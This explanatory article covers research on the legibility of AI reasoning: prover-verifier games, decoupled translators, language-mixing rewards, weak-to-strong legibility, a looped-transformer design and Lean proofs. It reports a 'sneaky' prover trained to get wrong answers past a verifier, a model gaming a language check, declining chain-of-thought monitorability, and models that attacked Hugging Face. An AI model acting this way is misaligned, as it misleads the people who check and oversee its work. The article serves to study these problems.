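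1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. In the opening round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reinforcement learning rewards it for convincing right solutions in the helpful role and for convincing wrong ones in the sneaky role.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. They then reset both models to their original weights and start the next round.

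A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training material for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward compares several solutions to the same problem. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the group. Let a be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is then

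R = a × V′ if V′ is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise

The table gives an invented example with an average score of 0.75.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Right | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets −1 for any solution that fails to convince the verifier, whether the solution is right or wrong. This pushes the prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow, but it also penalises right answers that are hard to explain.

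Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for every solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role. It worked less well, probably because the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. With the main reward, a small classifier could distinguish the two styles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but it did hardly better than chance in the last round.

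The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions degenerated. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover wrote at length about "useful notations" and gave an answer in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

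They also proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness are both achievable. In that version, the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training real networks will reach this outcome.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

The sneaky prover's early mistakes were easy to spot, such as adding 45 and 90 and getting 110. By a later round, some of its errors were much harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate pays $100. The division gives 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. The prover's steps after the division are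 all correct given its wrong result. Other late mistakes were still crude, such as a claim that November has 11 days.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new sneaky provers with three different rewards, and the provers generally needed more training to find a weakness in later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attack succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. These tests covered only three kinds of attack, so they can't establish that the verifier is sound against every possible prover.

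To find out whether people benefited too, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or paper. The solutions came from the prover before training, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained with an ordinary outcome reward.

The outcome reward made solutions much harder to judge. The prover began to solve each problem in several different ways, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible, even though its answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to notice mistakes. Over the rounds, people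 judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the untrained prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

This is good evidence that training for a weak model's benefit can also help people. However, the main study included only the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so it can't show whether people would spot deliberate deception. An earlier pilot did include sneaky solutions, and people's accuracy on them fell over the rounds. The pilot had only ten participants, who worked through the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the fall is real, the game makes the prover better at misleading people, because they aren't trained on each new trick as the verifier is.

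"Correct" in this game also means only that the final answer is right, so a false positive solution counts as correct and a person who rejects it counts as mistaken. One solution people had to judge includes the claim that "the pink frog is a green toad" because the two weigh the same, but it reaches the right total of 260 pounds. The instructions told people to overlook language problems, so most would presumably accept it. A solution with a serious mathematical gap would be a harder case, and neither the reward nor the scoring directly penalises such a gap.

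### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) give the figures as 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. According to OpenAI's summary, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone did.

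The game's design may cause part of the tax. The same network plays both provers, and the helpful prover's accuracy often dropped towards the end of a round, possibly because the network was also learning to write wrong solutions. The text is also both the working the model uses to find the answer and the explanation the verifier reads. The best text for one purpose may not suit the other, as when a mathematician's rough notes differ from the published proof. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into a legible justification, and warned that their measurement might overstate the tax.

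Kim and Lee tested this suggestion. They trained a solver with an outcome reward, then fixed its weights. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier would accept them. As in the original game, it also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers. The researchers gave it the right answer in this role so that it could avoid it. They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever the answer is right, but the definition doesn't require every answer to be right, because the translator can't correct the solver's mistakes without changing its answer.

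| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Original game, as rerun by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also keep its accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't test them with people.

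The 22.3% probably also overstates the accuracy lost in the original game. It comes from a similar method on different models, and the loss of about 35 points is much larger than the 20 points in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version had no room for a chain of thought before the proof, which could be another main cause of the loss. The solver and translator were both 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion weights. The experiment doesn't show whether a translator would work for a current reasoning model, whose chain of thought may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

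### A clear write-up of someone else's work

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still had to present its answers. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the ordinary translator and the sneaky one then both have the objective of getting a wrong answer past the verifier. Their reward weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, an unusually convincing translation receives a penalty equal to its relative score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four, while an unconvincing one receives a fixed penalty of 2. The translator therefore still receives a smaller penalty for being somewhat convincing, and readers depend on the verifier to catch the wrong answers it presents.

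Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, because a translation can meet it without showing how the solver reached the answer. Suppose the solver has memorised from its training data that the answer to a problem is 809 and surrounds it with muddled steps. A good translator could replace those steps with a valid derivation of 809. A reader could check the derivation and safely accept the answer, but would have no warning that the solver might fail if someone changed the numbers.

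Translation can also remove evidence from the original chain. If the solver wrote that a professor favoured option B, the translator may drop the remark because it doesn't help the verifier check the answer. Tests of faithfulness would therefore need the solver's own chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. They treat legibility and explanation of the model's reasoning as separate properties, and argue that in high-stakes settings a correct answer matters more than people understanding how the model found it.

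Kirchner and colleagues warn, however, that any training pressure on the solver's original chain could limit the model's performance and make it more likely to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, a developer can leave that chain alone and use it to investigate how the model works, while readers use the translation to check the answer.

### Mixed languages

Kirchner and colleagues' outcome-trained prover shows that readability can decline without anyone intending it. If a model happens to reach more right answers while writing in a strange style, rewarding only the answers reinforces the style too.

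The best-known example is the mixture of English and Chinese in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought. To correct it in the next model, *DeepSeek-R1* added a second reward:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words

A 1,000-word chain of reasoning with 150 words in another language receives a reward of 0.85. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent. Accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

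The formula counts words but doesn't measure whether they make sense. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that a cruder version failed badly in a model called M-Thinker. One of the model's rewards came from a program that only detected which language a response was in, and another came from a stronger model that judged the reasoning. M-Thinker often produced poor text in the required language, with many Chinese and English words. It seems to have relied on its better reasoning in those two languages and added just enough of the required one to pass the language check.

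Mixing languages may be useful to the model. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason mostly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean, and in most cases they did better than models that reasoned in only one of the languages. On a multilingual version of AIME, *x1* (2026) found a net gain of 0.85% among responses that mixed languages more than before training and 0.11% among those that mixed them less, though this is only a correlation. Other researchers found that models were more accurate on logic puzzles without mixing.

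A mixture of languages isn't necessarily illegible either, since someone who reads both Korean and English could easily follow the mixed chains. Unreadable text is a more serious problem. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for passages with no meaning.

### What a weaker model can use

A chain of thought can consist of clear sentences and still be hard to follow because it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for such gaps in 84,396 chains from 12 open-weight reasoning models. They gave weak models, with about 1 and 4 billion weights, the beginning of a chain that had reached the right answer and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer beginnings and called the weak models' average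 accuracy transfer utility. For example, if a weak model is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of each chain, its transfer utility is 50%.

The table shows six of the models. Accuracy is the average over competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
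|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

More accurate models' chains tended to help weak models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest. This fits the two GPT-OSS models but not Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate, which suggests that a capable model can write chains that weaker models can use. Length seems to matter more than accuracy. Longer chains usually had higher transfer utility, and the GPT-OSS models write fairly concisely.

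A chain that helps a weak model finish a problem may not help it find a mistake, so Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether chains were right or wrong. They scored the judgements by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the wrong chains and rarely flags right ones. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, the score was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's chains, 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. The three models made different mistakes, and GPT-OSS-120B's may simply have been subtler. But transfer utility also predicted how well weak models judged mathematics solutions that the researchers had inserted an error into.

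The relationship disappeared on the science questions once the researchers accounted for length. A weak model can recheck algebra, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned, however clear the chain of thought is. People probably face the same limit, although this study, like Kim and Lee's, included no human readers. The study also left out leading commercial models, because their developers release only summaries of the chains of thought.

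Ordinary training is unlikely to reverse any decline. Among solutions with right answers, scores from three reward models, including a process reward model, barely correlated with transfer utility. Developers who want reasoning that weaker readers can use will have to reward that quality separately.

### Computation between the words

Changes to a model's design can also reduce how much of its work appears in the text. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a transformer with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before writing anything. This can match a standard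 model's performance with 50% to 90% less computation, according to studies Kahn mentions.

Each extra loop lets the model carry a computation further without writing down an intermediate result, so a fully looped model might write only its final answer. Astra still writes a chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects that, for other reasons, chains of thought will become harder to monitor. He said OpenAI would publish more about the design later.

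Critics disagreed about what the main danger was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Others worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

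How much Astra's design affects legibility depends on how many loops it uses and what it computes in them. OpenAI had disclosed neither when Kahn wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, or how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but doesn't attribute the decline to looping.

### Proofs that a program can check

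Reasoning is most legible when checking it takes no judgement, as when a program checks a Lean proof. Confident wording can't affect the result, and if the program has no bugs, it will reject every invalid proof, however capable or deceptive the prover. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, exposed their verifier only to the attacks they thought to try.

Completeness is much harder to achieve. The program rejects a correct argument if the model can't write out every step in Lean, and GPT-6 Astra managed this for only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the same imbalance in Self-Proving Models, a method by Amit and colleagues in which a model answers questions from a hand-programmed verifier. Soundness must hold for every prover, but researchers can only measure how often the model convinces the verifier on a typical range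 of problems.

Formal checking becomes more valuable as models produce more mathematics than experts can read. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and cautioned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Lean can check the steps of a formal proof, which lets a mathematician concentrate on what has been proved. Someone still has to read the arguments for the remaining results.

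Formal proofs still need care, because a valid proof can establish the wrong statement, such as one weaker than the original question requires. Suppose the question asks how many positive solutions the equation (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab has. A model could state in Lean only that a = 1/2 and b = 1 is a solution, and Lean would accept a one-line calculation as proof. That proof would leave out the hard part, which is showing that there are no other positive solutions.

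The formal language may also use a familiar symbol in an unfamiliar way. Lean's standard mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, which is convenient for programmers. A user can therefore prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem about every whole number that is both odd and divisible by four is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists.

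A reader can find these faults by studying the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This may still require an expert, especially when a research problem depends on long chains of definitions. If a manuscript accompanies the proof, the reader also has to check that the two make the same claim, because the program doesn't check the manuscript.

A formal proof also doesn't record how the model found it. The model may have adapted a published argument or tried thousands of approaches that failed, and the program would accept the same proof either way. Outside mathematics, a program can at most check that a conclusion follows from stated premises about, for example, a patient or a contract, and someone still has to establish that the premises are true.
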